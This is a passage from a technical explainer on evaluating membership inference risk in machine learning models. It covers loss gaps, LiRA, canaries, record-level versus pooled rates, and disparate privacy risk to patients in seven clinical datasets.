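Average measures remain useful because the TPR at a low FPR can be the same for a weak leak that affects everyone and a strong one that affects a few. Suppose that in one model, training raises every member's score by one standard deviation. In another, 1.7% of members get scores that no non-member reaches, and the rest have scores distributed like those of non-members. With normally distributed scores, both models have a TPR of 1.8% at an FPR of 0.1%, but the AUC is 0.76 for the first and 0.51 for the second.

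An insurer satisfied with moderate evidence about many people would learn far more from the first model. An evaluator who reports only the TPR at a low FPR would call the two models equally leaky. Reporting only the AUC would make the second model look safe, even though 1.7% of its members are fully exposed.

The AUC uses all the test records, so it can be estimated more precisely than a rate based on a handful of false positives, and it is suitable for detecting small average effects. If the AUC is clearly above 0.5 and the evaluator assigned membership at random, the model leaks some membership information. An AUC near 0.5 doesn't show that every record is safe.

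### Why a low loss is not leakage

The loss attack does not account for how difficult each record is. Three invented records illustrate why an attack should compare a record's loss with and without training on it. The spread is the standard deviation of a record's loss over many models. For simplicity, it is the same whether or not the models were trained on the record.

| Record | Observed loss | Average loss if in training | Average loss if left out | Spread |
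|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy member | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Hard non-member | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Atypical member | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The easy member has by far the lowest loss, but this reveals almost nothing about membership because the loss would have been nearly the same if the model had not trained on it. The hard non-member has a high loss either way, perhaps because the picture is blurred. Only the atypical member's loss reveals that it was in the training set, because a model that had not trained on it would hardly ever have a loss as low as 0.5. A single threshold high enough to classify it as a member would also misclassify every easy non-member with a loss of 0.012.

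What counts is the loss gap, the difference between the two averages:

loss gap = μ_out − μ_in

Here μ_in is the record's average loss over models trained with it, and μ_out is its average loss over models trained without it. The gaps are 0.002 for the easy member, 0.2 for the hard non-member and 3.0 for the atypical member. A gap of 0.2 would be easy to detect if the loss hardly varied between models, and hard to detect if it varied a lot. Carlini and colleagues therefore divide the gap by the two standard deviations:

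d = |μ_in − μ_out| / (σ_in + σ_out)

This standardised gap is 0.1 for the easy member, 0.2 for the hard non-member and 3 for the atypical member. If the losses were normally distributed, an attacker who set a separate threshold for each record, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, would detect the record's presence in 0.2%, 0.4% and 99.8% of the models trained on it. (Real losses are not normally distributed, which is why LiRA transforms them first.)

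The hard non-member also has a loss gap, because the gap measures how exposed a record would be if someone included it in the training data. This model was not trained on that record, so there is no membership to detect.

Records differ in their average loss when included in training and in their average loss when left out. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and plotted the losses of four images in both cases. An image can be unusual, with a high loss when left out, but easy to fit, with a very low loss once included. It can also be typical but hard to fit. The gap between the two losses is largest for unusual images that are easy to fit.

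They also added 1,000 foreign images to the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set and computed d for each. For ordinary CIFAR-10 images, d was close to 0. It was somewhat larger for correctly labelled images of the same classes from another collection, larger still for CIFAR-100 images with random labels, and largest for CIFAR-10 images with random labels. A model is unlikely to label a picture of a dog "truck" unless it was trained on that example, so d is large for randomly labelled images.

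### The generalisation gap

Yeom and colleagues proved a general link between losses and the average success of attacks. The generalisation gap is the model's average loss on new records minus its average loss on training records. Suppose that the loss can never exceed some limit B. Their attack queries the model on a record, computes its loss ℓ, and says "non-member" with probability ℓ/B. This gives:

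- TPR = 1 − (average loss on members)/B
- FPR = 1 − (average loss on non-members)/B
- advantage = TPR − FPR = (generalisation gap)/B

If the limit on the loss is 5 and the average losses are 0.1 on training records and 0.6 on new ones, the advantage is 10 percentage points. In the special case where the loss is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, the advantage equals the accuracy gap, which is the earlier result for a crude attack.

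The generalisation gap is also the average of the individual loss gaps over records and training runs. Like balanced accuracy, it can therefore hide a few highly exposed records. The average is 0.003 if one record in 1,000 has a loss gap of 3.0 and the others have none, but also if every record has a gap of 0.003.

A large generalisation gap is thus enough to make an attack possible, but leakage can occur without one. Yeom and colleagues showed this with a dishonest training program that shares a secret key with the attacker:

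1. For each training record, the program uses the key to compute a random-looking image and a random-looking label, and adds this pair to the training data.
2. To test a record, the attacker computes the same image from the record and the key, and asks the model to classify it.
3. If the model's answer matches the secret label, the attacker says "member".

Each record had three keys, so a match by luck would be rare. On three image datasets, sufficiently large networks gave the attacker an advantage of at least 90 percentage points, while the models' accuracy fell by only 1.4 to 4.7 points. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the gap between training and test accuracy stayed below two points, yet the attack worked about as well as on CIFAR-100, where the gap was at least 80 points.

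Honest developers don't train models this way, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much ordinary models leak. It does show that a small generalisation gap doesn't prove privacy. Among ordinary CIFAR-10 models with identical gaps between training and test accuracy, Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was 100 times higher for some than for others.

### Small accuracy gaps and large loss gaps

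Such differences arise partly because accuracy ignores confidence. Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 99.9% for each training image and 80% for each new one. It classifies every image correctly, so the accuracy gap is zero. But the loss is 0.001 on each training image and 0.22 on each new one, so an attacker could tell them apart perfectly.

In this example, the ratio of the two losses is more informative than the difference, which looks modest. Yeom and colleagues also used a ratio in their analysis of regression models, because the size of a squared error depends on the units of the outcome. If the prediction errors are normally distributed, the advantage of the best attack on a single error depends only on the ratio of their standard deviation on new records to that on training records. When this ratio is 2, the advantage is 32 percentage points.

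Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues measured the ratio of test loss to training loss for their classifiers. Their CIFAR-10 results, from the experiments described in the previous section, were:

| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Training loss | Test loss | Loss ratio | Online LiRA, TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.94% | 93.63% | 0.0032 | 0.2272 | 71.0 | 10.27% |
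| Regularised | 98.78% | 94.09% | 0.1351 | 0.2535 | 1.88 | 2.72% |
| Regularised, with transfer learning | 98.70% | 97.00% | 0.1210 | 0.1647 | 1.36 | 0.52% |

Regularisation narrowed the accuracy gap only from 6.3 to 4.7 percentage points, but it cut the loss ratio from 71.0 to 1.88 and LiRA's TPR by almost three quarters. Nearly all of the change in the ratio came from the training loss, which rose about fortyfold because the regularised models no longer made extremely confident predictions on their training images.

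Across 41 combinations of dataset, model and training method, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues describe a clear monotonic relationship between the loss ratio and LiRA's success. They suggest the ratio as a simple proxy for privacy risk that requires no attack. The overall trend is convincing, but their own tables contain several exceptions:

| Models | Loss ratio | Online LiRA, TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
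| CIFAR-10, original | 71.0 | 10.27% |
| CIFAR-100, original | 10.16 | 15.79% |
| CIFAR-10, regularised | 1.88 | 2.72% |
| CIFAR-100, regularised, with transfer learning | 1.84 | 2.37% |
| Shopping records, original | 1.70 | 4.49% |
| CIFAR-100, regularised | 1.50 | 3.10% |
| Traffic signs, original | 1.37 | 0.27% |

The original CIFAR-100 models have a much lower ratio than the original CIFAR-10 models, but LiRA finds more of their members. The shopping models have a lower ratio but a higher TPR than the regularised CIFAR-10 models. Even on CIFAR-100 alone, transfer learning raised the ratio from 1.50 to 1.84 while the TPR fell. The ratio can separate badly overfitted models from the rest, but it cannot rank models whose ratios are all below 2.

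Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues warn that a low ratio may also mean that the model has learned too little, so its losses are similarly high on all records. Their traffic-sign models with regularisation and transfer learning had an almost perfect ratio of 1.01, but their test loss was 0.3175, compared with 0.0614 for the original models. Their accuracy was slightly better, at 98.9%, so these models had learned the task and were just less confident. A reader needs both the accuracy and the absolute losses to tell the two explanations apart.

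### Estimating a record's loss gap from one model

The loss ratio describes a whole model, so an evaluator needs each record's loss gap to find the exposed records. Measuring these gaps directly requires training many models with and without each record. Two recent methods try to estimate which records have large gaps from a single training run.

Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, start from linear regression, where the effect of leaving out a record has an exact formula. It uses the record's leverage h, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the record's own outcome pulls the model's prediction towards it. Records with unusual features have high leverage. If e is the model's prediction error on a training record, the error without that record would have been e/(1 − h). With squared errors as losses,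 the gap is therefore

loss gap = e²/(1 − h)² − e²

Two training records can have the same loss even when one is far more exposed than the other. Suppose both have an error of 2 and so a loss of 4. The first has a leverage of 0.01. If the model had been trained without it, its loss would have been 4.08, a gap of 0.08. The second has a leverage of 0.5. If the model had been trained without it, its error would have been 4 and its loss 16, a gap of 12.

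The formula also explains why a high training loss can be a warning sign. Among records known to be members, a higher loss at the same leverage means a larger gap, because the model's error on the record remains large even after training on it has reduced that error. The loss attack, by contrast, uses a low loss as evidence of membership. Dorseuil and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, the expected gap in linear regression is inversely proportional to the number of training records.

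Neural networks have no exact formula of this kind, so Dorseuil and colleagues use two approximations from statistics. For linear regression, these give 2e²h and 2e²h/(1 − h). For the record with a leverage of 0.5, the estimates are 4 and 8 instead of the true 12, so both understate the gap for the most influential records. They don't need to be exact if they are only used to rank records. Dorseuil and colleagues apply them to the last layer of a trained network, treating the output of the earlier layers as the record's features. On CIFAR-10, scoring all the records took 30 seconds, whereas training 200 shadow models took 13 hours. A version that used the whole network took more than two hours and was less accurate.

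To test the estimates, they used LiRA to find the 1% of training records most exposed across 200 models. They then checked how many of these were in the top 5% by each estimate. Picking 5% of the records at random would find 5% of them on average.

| Data and model | Found by plain loss | Found by loss-gap estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cell images, only last layer trained | 74.3% | 90.4% |
| House prices, neural network | 52.2% | 74.9% |
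| CIFAR-10, small neural network | 53.7% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-100, larger neural network | 23.5% | 36.8% |
| Film review sentences, whole language model trained | 28.2% | 28.8% |
| House prices, ridge regression | 12.3% | 13.3% |
| Film review sentences, only last layer trained | 10.7% | 8.2% |
| ImageNet-100 photographs, large neural network | 22.1% | 18.3% |

(The table shows the second approximation. The first gave similar results. They also tested a very small dataset on building energy, where the results were too noisy to interpret.)

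The estimate works well in some of these cases and hardly at all in others. It does poorly for ridge regression even though the theory is nearly exact there, probably because a simple model trained on thousands of records has tiny loss gaps. This leaves little exposure to predict, and LiRA's own ranking is mostly noise. Something similar may apply to the film reviews with only the last layer trained, because that model learned very little.

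The failure on ImageNet-100 is more worrying because those models leaked the most. Some of them classified up to 99% of their training images correctly. Dorseuil and colleagues suggest that when a model fits nearly all its training data, the remaining losses no longer show which records were difficult to learn, and so provide little information for the estimate. However, they also had to use a cruder approximation for such a large network.

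The estimates identify the most exposed records much better than they rank all records. Their rank correlation with LiRA, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 but 0.30 for the house-price network and 0.04 for the film-review model with only its last layer trained. They also matched LiRA better than they matched RMIA, another shadow-model attack, which compares each record with other records.

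### Loss traces

In *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, Pollock, Shilov and colleagues (2024) avoid the problem with fully fitted models by looking at the losses during training. The final loss does not separate how hard a record is from how far the model has memorised it. A typical frog picture reaches a low loss within a few epochs (passes over the training data). The loss for a frog of an unusual colour may stay high until epoch 70 and then drop to the same low value, so the two pictures cannot be told apart by their final losses.

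One method records the loss of every training record after each epoch and computes each record's interquartile range, the difference between the 75th and 25th percentiles of its losses. For example, in a 100-epoch run, a record whose loss is 0.02 for all but the first few epochs has a range of zero, because both percentiles are 0.02. A record whose loss is about 2.5 for 60 epochs and 0.02 for the other 40 has a range of about 2.5. Recording the losses made training about 20% slower at worst.

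The test used CIFAR-10 models that classified over 99% of their training images correctly. LiRA, with 256 shadow models and an FPR of 0.1%, flagged 2,435 of the 25,000 members, or just under 10%. It flagged 92% of the 250 records with the largest interquartile ranges, but 21% of the 250 with the highest final losses, about twice as many as a random choice would give. For the top 5% of records by each measure, the figures were 76% and 20%. Across five combinations of dataset and model, ranking by interquartile range had a precision between 79% and 97% in the top 1%, and its rank correlation with LiRA over all members was between 0.50 and 0.75.

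The final loss had a rank correlation of 0.81 with LiRA's ranking in Dorseuil and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, against 0.16 for Pollock and colleagues' main model. The two teams measured exposure differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But Dorseuil and colleagues trained a small network for 25 epochs, while Pollock and colleagues trained a larger one for 100, so the gap fits the idea that the final loss stops being informative once a model has fitted nearly all its data.

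Loss traces have limits of their own:

- Somebody has to record the losses during training, so an outside auditor with only the finished model cannot use them.
- They provide a ranking but no threshold. Every model has a top 1%, including a model that leaks nothing, and the score does not show how many records are at risk.
- They work less well when training limits the influence of each record. With the gradient clipping used in DP-SGD but no added noise, precision in the top 5% was 37% with mild clipping and 15% with stricter clipping, using a more lenient FPR of 1%. This was still better than the final loss, which reached 12% and 1%.

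Pollock and colleagues suggest that the average interquartile range might also indicate a whole model's risk. Their data support this only for comparisons across datasets. Among their three CIFAR-10 models, the one with the highest average, 0.64, had the lowest LiRA TPR, 5.4%. The other two had averages of 0.37 and 0.46 and TPRs of 8.6% and 9.7%.

An attack that uses very few shadow models can be as effective as loss traces. When Pollock and colleagues counted a record as exposed if any of three strong attacks flagged it, loss traces had a precision of 93% in the top 1%. RMIA with two shadow models had 96%, and LiRA with 16 had 99%. A developer who can train two more models therefore doesn't need to rely on loss traces alone.

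### When losses can stand in for an attack

If the average loss is much higher on new records than on training records from the same distribution, that is enough to show that the model leaks. Yeom and colleagues give an attack that exploits the difference. Their formula needs a bounded loss, but an evaluator can cap the usual loss before averaging. A developer can also use the ratio of the two losses to discard the worst training settings for a given dataset before spending days on shadow models.

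Loss traces and loss-gap estimates are useful for finding records that deserve attention, for example when choosing canaries for an audit. They save less work when the evaluator intends to run LiRA anyway, because one batch of shadow models serves all the records and a shortlist doesn't reduce the compute needed to train it.

None of these quantities can show that a model is safe. Suppose one record in 1,000 has a loss gap of 3.0, the others have none, and the average training loss is 0.1. The test loss is then 0.103 and the loss ratio is 1.03, which is better than for almost any model in the study by Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues. An attacker could still identify that one record almost every time. The ratio is even less informative if a defence alters the model's outputs to disguise the loss.

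Per-sample losses also cannot replace an attack when a paper has to report an error rate. A claim that an attacker can find 2% of the members at an FPR of 0.1% requires a threshold and scores for non-members, and ranking the training records by loss provides neither.

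## Individual records hidden by an average

A true positive rate of 4% could mean that an attack finds the same 4% of members every time and never finds the others. It could also mean that it finds each member in 4% of training runs. The first is a disaster for a few people, while the second is a small risk for everyone. The usual evaluation can't tell them apart because it pools the guesses about many records. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, therefore distinguish two kinds of rate:

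| | Fixed | Random | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population-level | The model, and one threshold for all records | The record | Share of members that score above the threshold | Share of non-members that score above the threshold |
| Record-level | The record, and a threshold of its own | The other training records and the training run | Share of models trained with the record on which it scores above its threshold | Share of models trained without the record on which it scores above its threshold |

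Evaluators can measure a population-level rate on one trained model, although they often average it over several. Measuring a record-level rate requires many models, because an attack on a single model gives only one yes-or-no result for that record.

### A mechanism that exposes one person

Aerni and colleagues use an extreme example, which they call "name and shame", to show how far the two rates can differ. A mechanism takes a training set and publishes a single bit, which is 1 if one particular person, Anna, is in the set and 0 if she is not. This is useless as a model, but it completely reveals Anna's membership and nothing about anyone else.

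For Anna, the record-level TPR is 100% at an FPR of 0%. At the population level, an attacker can only guess about everyone except Anna, so with |D| test records

TPR ≤ FPR + 1/|D|

At an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR is at most 0.2% with 1,000 test records, 0.102% with 50,000 and 0.1001% with a million. These figures are averages over the coin toss that decides whether Anna is a member. When she is, she is one of only |D|/2 members, so the gap between TPR and FPR is twice as large. The mechanism looks safer as the dataset grows, although Anna's risk stays the same. In the same way, a developer can improve any model's population-level result by adding well-protected records to the test set.

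The mechanism provides no meaningful differential privacy. With a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0%, the inequality TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ holds only if δ is 1, which guarantees no privacy.

### The most exposed image in CIFAR-10

To see whether real models have the same problem, Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 CIFAR-10 models without any defence. Each had trained on a random half of the 50,000 training images, so every image was a member for half of the models. They used 64 of the models as shadow models for LiRA and attacked the other 19,936. This gave them a score for every image on every target model, and they grouped the scores in two ways:

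- By model, which gives 19,936 ROC curves, each over 50,000 images. The average TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was 4%.
- By image, which gives 50,000 ROC curves, each over 19,936 models. For the most exposed image, the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was 99.9%.

The attack and its scores are the same in both cases. An evaluator who reported only the 4% figure would miss an image that the attack almost always detects.

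The most exposed images were mislabelled (people labelled "truck"), ambiguous (a bird on a car) or atypical (a boat on land, an airplane without wings). *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) found similar images using a different type of network, including a cat hidden behind a red net and a tiny bird in a blue sky. Images close to the centre of their class were clear and easy to classify.

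This fits the linear regression theory of Dorseuil and colleagues, in which a record's expected loss gap is roughly proportional to its squared error times its leverage. A record with three times the error and four times the leverage of another has about 36 times the expected gap. The most exposed records are therefore both unusual and hard to predict from the rest of the data.

### Canaries that imitate the most exposed record

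Few evaluators can train 20,000 models. The number has to be large because measuring a low FPR takes many trials in which the record is a non-member. With 64 models, each image has only 32 such trials, so a single false positive gives an FPR of 3%. Testing more records on each model gives more trials, but the result reflects the worst record only if the others are about as exposed.

Aerni and colleagues compared several choices of test records:

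| Test records | Target models | Non-member trials | False positives allowed at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 images | 1 at a time | 25,000 | 25 | 4% |
| The most exposed image | 19,936 | about 10,000 | about 10 | 99.9% |
| The 500 most exposed images | 19,936 | about 5 million | about 5,000 | 63% |
| 500 mislabelled canaries | 64 | 16,000 | 16 | close to that of the most exposed image |

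The canaries were randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images with random wrong labels. Each canary was separately assigned to the training sets of a random half of the models. Each model was then the target in turn, with the other 63 as shadow models.

The pooled rate for the 500 most exposed natural images is only 63% because exposure falls quickly after the first few. The mislabelled canaries are all highly exposed because a model rarely predicts a random wrong label unless it trained on that example. Their average is therefore close to the value for each canary.

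A good canary also must not help the model learn the other canaries. If an evaluator inserted 500 pictures of boats on land, the model would learn that boats can be on land, and each picture would become less exposed. Random wrong labels avoid this problem because they have no pattern for the model to learn.

The canaries hardly affect the model's usefulness. In their main experiments, Aerni and colleagues trained every model on the other 49,500 training images. Without a defence, the model's accuracy was 94.5% when the 500 test images had correct labels and 94.1% when they had wrong ones. The TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was 13.4% with correct labels and 100.0% with wrong ones.

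The best canaries depend on how the model learns. A method that learns mostly from unlabelled images does not memorise wrong labels, so Aerni and colleagues used unrelated photographs from another collection as canaries for such methods. They know of no systematic way to find the strongest canaries for a given method. A low TPR on canaries may therefore mean that the evaluator chose weak canaries.

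### One threshold gives many false positive rates

Population-level rates can also be misleading because they are averages. To measure a low FPR without thousands of models, evaluators often pool the LiRA scores of many records on several models and set a single threshold. Jälkö and colleagues prove that the pooled FPR and TPR are then the averages of the records' own FPRs and TPRs at that threshold. When the pooled FPR is 1%, individual records can therefore have much higher or lower FPRs.

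Consider an invented dataset in which training raises the model's transformed confidence by 3 standard deviations for half the records and by 0.5 for the other half. For the weakly exposed records, LiRA's two fitted curves nearly coincide, so the likelihood ratio rarely gets far from 1. A threshold of about 5.3 gives a pooled FPR of 1%, but nearly all the false positives come from the strongly exposed half:

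| Records | FPR, one threshold on LiRA scores | TPR, one threshold on LiRA scores | FPR, rescaled scores | TPR, rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly exposed | 2.0% | 82.7% | 1.0% | 75.0% |
| Weakly exposed | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.4% |
| Average | 1.0% | 41.4% | 1.0% | 39.2% |

The last two columns use a rescaling that Jälkö and colleagues propose:

1. Take the target model's transformed confidence on the record.
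2. Subtract the record's average over the shadow models trained without it.
3. Divide by the standard deviation over the same shadow models.
4. Reverse the sign if training on the record lowers the confidence instead of raising it.

If the transformed confidences are Gaussian, the rescaled scores of every non-member follow the standard normal distribution, and a threshold of 2.33 gives each record an FPR of 1%. Offline LiRA works in nearly the same way, so it avoids the problem. If training changes the spread of a record's confidence as well as its average, the rescaled threshold is no longer the best test for that record, but the FPR is still correct.

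Jälkö and colleagues tested the rescaling on models for census records and for CIFAR-10. As a reference, they trained 4,096 shadow models and directly computed the average record-level TPR at an FPR of 1%. Plain pooling overestimated this average, while the rescaled scores gave a close estimate with as few as 64 shadow models.

Plain pooling gives the higher TPR because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a single threshold on accurate likelihood ratios finds as many members as possible for a given total number of false positives. An attacker with a long list of candidates should therefore use a single threshold, and plain pooling correctly measures that attacker's success. The rescaled rate instead measures how often the attack finds an average member when every non-member has the same risk of a false accusation. Neither average shows the risk to the most exposed record, as Jälkö and colleagues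 stress.

### Shadow models trained on one finite pool

LiRA can also overestimate the exposure of each record because, as mentioned earlier, shadow training sets drawn from one limited pool overlap and make the fitted Gaussians too narrow. Jälkö and colleagues estimate the size of this effect with a standard result from survey sampling:

observed variance ≈ true variance × (1 − N/N₊)

N is the number of records in each training set, and N₊ is the number in the pool. Many evaluations train each model on half the pool, which halves the variance.

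Suppose that training on a record raises the model's transformed confidence by 0.7, and that the true standard deviation is 1 both with and without the record. If both distributions are Gaussian, the AUC is

Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, and the μs and σs are the averages and standard deviations of the record's confidence with and without training on it. The true AUC is Φ(0.7/√2), or 0.69. When each training set contains half the pool, both variances fall to 0.5, and the AUC reads as Φ(0.7), or about 0.76. It would read as 0.70 if each set contained a tenth of the pool, and 0.94 if it contained nine tenths.

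The simplest correction divides each fitted variance by 1 − N/N₊. The target models usually come from the same pool, so the evaluator also has to spread out their scores by moving each one away from the average of its group (members or non-members). This step requires the true membership labels, so it is part of the evaluation, not the attack.

The simple correction can overshoot because some of the variance comes from sources other than the choice of training records, such as random starting weights, which make models differ even when they train on identical data. Suppose that 0.6 of the true variance of 1 comes from the training records and 0.4 from other sources. Training on half the pool halves only the first part, so the observed variance is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 and the measured AUC is 0.72. Dividing by 0.5 raises the variance to 1.4, which gives an AUC of 0.66 instead of the true 0.69.

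The evaluator can separate the two parts by training shadow models with two different values of N/N₊ and seeing how the variance changes. In tests on images of tissue samples, both corrections brought the average AUC close to a reference from a much larger population. On census records, the simple correction gave values that were too low when each training set used a large share of the pool, and the two-part correction was usually closer. Jälkö and colleagues recommend applying at least the simple correction in every evaluation with shadow models.

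### One dataset or many

Aerni and colleagues' record-level rates are themselves averages across training sets, because each of their 20,000 models was trained on a different half of CIFAR-10. In *Lost in the Averages*, Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024) argue that someone about to release a model should measure the risk in the dataset that model was trained on. A 95-year-old who is the only very old person in a sample of 1,000 people would be easier to detect than the same person in a sample with several.

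They measured the risk to the same records in two ways:

- With varying datasets, they drew a new dataset for every model and added the target record to half of them.
- With a fixed dataset, they used the same other records for every model, so that the models differed mainly in the randomness of training. For half the models, they replaced the target record with another one chosen at random.

Most of the tests used synthetic data generators, which learn from a real table and produce an artificial one. For each method, Guépin and colleagues trained 1,000 generators per target record, each on 1,000 census records. They classified a record as high-risk if the attack's AUC was above 0.8. With one generator, 94% of the records that were high-risk in the fixed dataset appeared low-risk when the datasets varied. In three other combinations of generator and data, the figure was between 67% and 94%.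 For an image classifier trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, it was 40%.

These percentages overstate the problem. An average over datasets varies less than its individual values, so few records average above 0.8. The percentages also leave out the opposite error, in which a record looks riskier on average than it is in the actual dataset. For the generator with the 94% figure, the two AUCs typically differed by 0.07, and by more than 0.1 for 15% of records.

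But the difference can matter for an individual. In a later version of the paper, Krčo, Guépin and colleagues (2025) followed one record through 15 datasets. Its AUC ranged from about 0.5, or no detectable risk, to about 0.8, while the varying-dataset method gave 0.62. The differences shrank but did not disappear as the datasets grew from 200 to 10,000 records.

Fixing the dataset matters more if the attacker knows a lot about it. Guépin and colleagues tested the attacker that differential privacy is meant to stop, who knows the whole dataset except whether the target record is in it. With a fixed dataset, this attacker's average AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.60 for an ordinary attacker. With varying datasets, the averages were 0.64 and 0.60, even though the stronger attacker knew the datasets used in the evaluation.

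The ordinary attacker's average AUC was 0.60 with either method, so the choice of method may not matter if the evaluator only wants an average over many records. Similarly, Aerni and colleagues checked whether keeping the other training images fixed made their test images look more exposed, and found a negligible effect on the pooled rates.

Guépin and colleagues measure something different from Jälkö and colleagues, so the two groups' advice seems to conflict. Jälkö and colleagues treat missing variation between datasets as a bias to correct. A developer who wants to know how well a training method will protect people in future datasets should include that variation, while a hospital about to release one model should exclude it. In the last numerical example, fixing the dataset would remove the 0.6 of variance that comes from the other records and raise the AUC from 0.69 to 0.78.

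Fixing the dataset takes more computation. Guépin and colleagues had to train a new set of models for every target record, whereas one batch of ordinary shadow models can be used for thousands of records. In their main experiments, Aerni and colleagues make a practical compromise by fixing most of the training data and randomising only the canaries.

### Is the worst record an artefact?

One objection to reporting the worst record is that the largest of 50,000 noisy estimates is bound to be high. This is a serious problem when there are few models. Suppose an evaluator has 64 models that leak nothing, and each record has 32 scores as a member and 32 as a non-member. By luck alone, the record that looks worst will have about 13 member scores above all its non-member scores. The evaluator would measure a TPR of about 40% for that record with no false positives.

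With the 19,936 target models in Aerni and colleagues' experiment, the same kind of luck would produce a TPR of only about 0.4% at an FPR of 0.1%, so luck cannot explain the 99.9%. An evaluator with fewer models can use half of them to choose the most exposed records and the other half to measure those records' rates. The list of most exposed records can also change between runs, as a later section explains. Canaries avoid the problem of lucky selection because the evaluator chooses them before seeing any scores.

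Deleting the exposed records as oddities doesn't solve the problem. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) removed the most vulnerable layer of records and found that the same attack then succeeded on a new layer that had previously been safe. A record's exposure depends on the rest of the data, so deleting the strangest records leaves other records as the strangest. They warn that, for the same reason, deleting one person's data from a model at that person's request could harm the privacy of others.

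Another objection is that canaries are not typical records. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against ML?*, discusses an earlier study that inserted random sequences into the training data of language models. He considers its results too pessimistic because such sequences are likely to be outliers, which are easier to detect than ordinary records. The criticism is fair if someone uses a canary rate to describe typical records. In Aerni and colleagues' experiments, the attack found 100.0% of the mislabelled canaries but only 13.4% of randomly chosen images.

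Aerni and colleagues use canaries to estimate the risk to the most exposed natural record, and they directly compared canaries with natural records on CIFAR-10. The image with a TPR of 99.9% was an ordinary part of the dataset. Some of the other highly exposed images were mislabelled, like the canaries, and label errors are common in real datasets. Aerni and colleagues also avoided datasets designed by an attacker, because developers who rely on defences without a formal guarantee usually argue that such extreme cases are unrealistic.

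That comparison covers only one dataset and ordinary training. If a dataset has carefully checked labels and few unusual records, mislabelled canaries may exaggerate the risk to its most exposed member. Jälkö and colleagues point out that real records can also be more exposed than the canaries. Where possible, an evaluator should therefore also test a few natural records, chosen for example by their loss traces, and measure their record-level rates on models not used to choose them.

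## Patients and demographic groups at higher risk

A patient may have dozens of X-rays in a training set, and an attacker who identifies any one of them as a member learns that the developer used that patient's data. An attack may also succeed more often in one group of patients than in another, where groups are defined, for instance, by sex, race or insurance. This difference is a group disparity. A pooled success rate does not measure the risk to an individual patient or the disparity between groups.

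### An audit of seven clinical datasets

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured the risk to individual patients in seven datasets:

| Dataset | Type of data | Records | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 224,313 | 64,539 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-rays | 377,110 | 65,379 |
| EMBED | Mammograms | 360,159 | 19,429 |
| FairVision | Images of the back of the eye | 28,542 | 28,542 |
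| Fitzpatrick 17k | Skin photographs | 16,523 | Unknown |
| PTB-XL | Electrocardiograms | 21,799 | 18,869 |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Emergency department records | 418,007 | 201,213 |

For each dataset, they trained 200 diagnostic models, each on a random half of the patients. Every record was therefore a member for about 100 models and a non-member for the rest. For each record, they fitted one Gaussian to its transformed confidences from each set of models, then calculated the record's AUC with the earlier formula for two Gaussians. A patient's score was the highest AUC among that patient's records.

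Knolle and colleagues tossed a coin for each patient to decide whether to include all of that patient's records in a model's training data or none. They had first tossed a coin for each record, but this led them to underestimate the risk to patients with several similar records, because some of the records left out of training were nearly identical to records the model had trained on.

In all seven datasets, LiRA's pooled AUC was close to 0.5, but a small number of patients were highly exposed, some almost perfectly identifiable. The pooled TPR at very low FPRs, such as 0.01%, did not reveal these patients either. The models were trained with care. They had about 1.5 million parameters, their training included measures against overfitting, and their diagnostic performance was within a few percentage points of published results.

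An attacker may need only part of a patient's record. Some emergency patients had high scores even when the attack used only 20 of the 64 features, such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. The attacker also needs access to the model and some computing power (TUM, *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models*, 2026).

Larger models exposed more people. These are the results for the skin photographs:

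| Model | Image width in pixels | Share with an AUC of 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Small residual network | 64 | None |
| Larger residual network | 64 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer | 64 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Same vision transformer | 128 | 1 in 10 |

Knolle and colleagues attribute the increase to model capacity, but the last and largest part of it came from giving the same transformer larger images. They also trained all the models with settings they had tuned for the small network, so better tuning might have reduced the larger models' leakage. Because the dataset has no patient identifiers, they counted each photograph as a separate patient. The X-ray models showed a similar trend, with lower attack success.

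### Does the method exaggerate the risk?

Taking the maximum AUC across a patient's records gives higher scores to patients with many records, partly by luck. With 100 models on each side, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.04. If the models leaked nothing and the errors were independent, a patient with 18 mammograms, about the average in EMBED, would have an expected maximum of 0.57. The highest AUC among all 360,159 records would be about 0.68, so luck cannot explain an AUC of 0.95.

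The rest of the effect is real, because more records give an attacker more chances. Using the maximum assumes that the attacker knows which record is the most revealing, which someone with shadow models can work out in advance. An attacker who instead tests all 18 mammograms at an FPR of 1% each, and classes the patient as a member if any test is positive, could have an FPR of up to 17%. Knolle and colleagues justify the maximum by arguing that one identified record is enough, and they also publish each patient's average score and the raw record scores.

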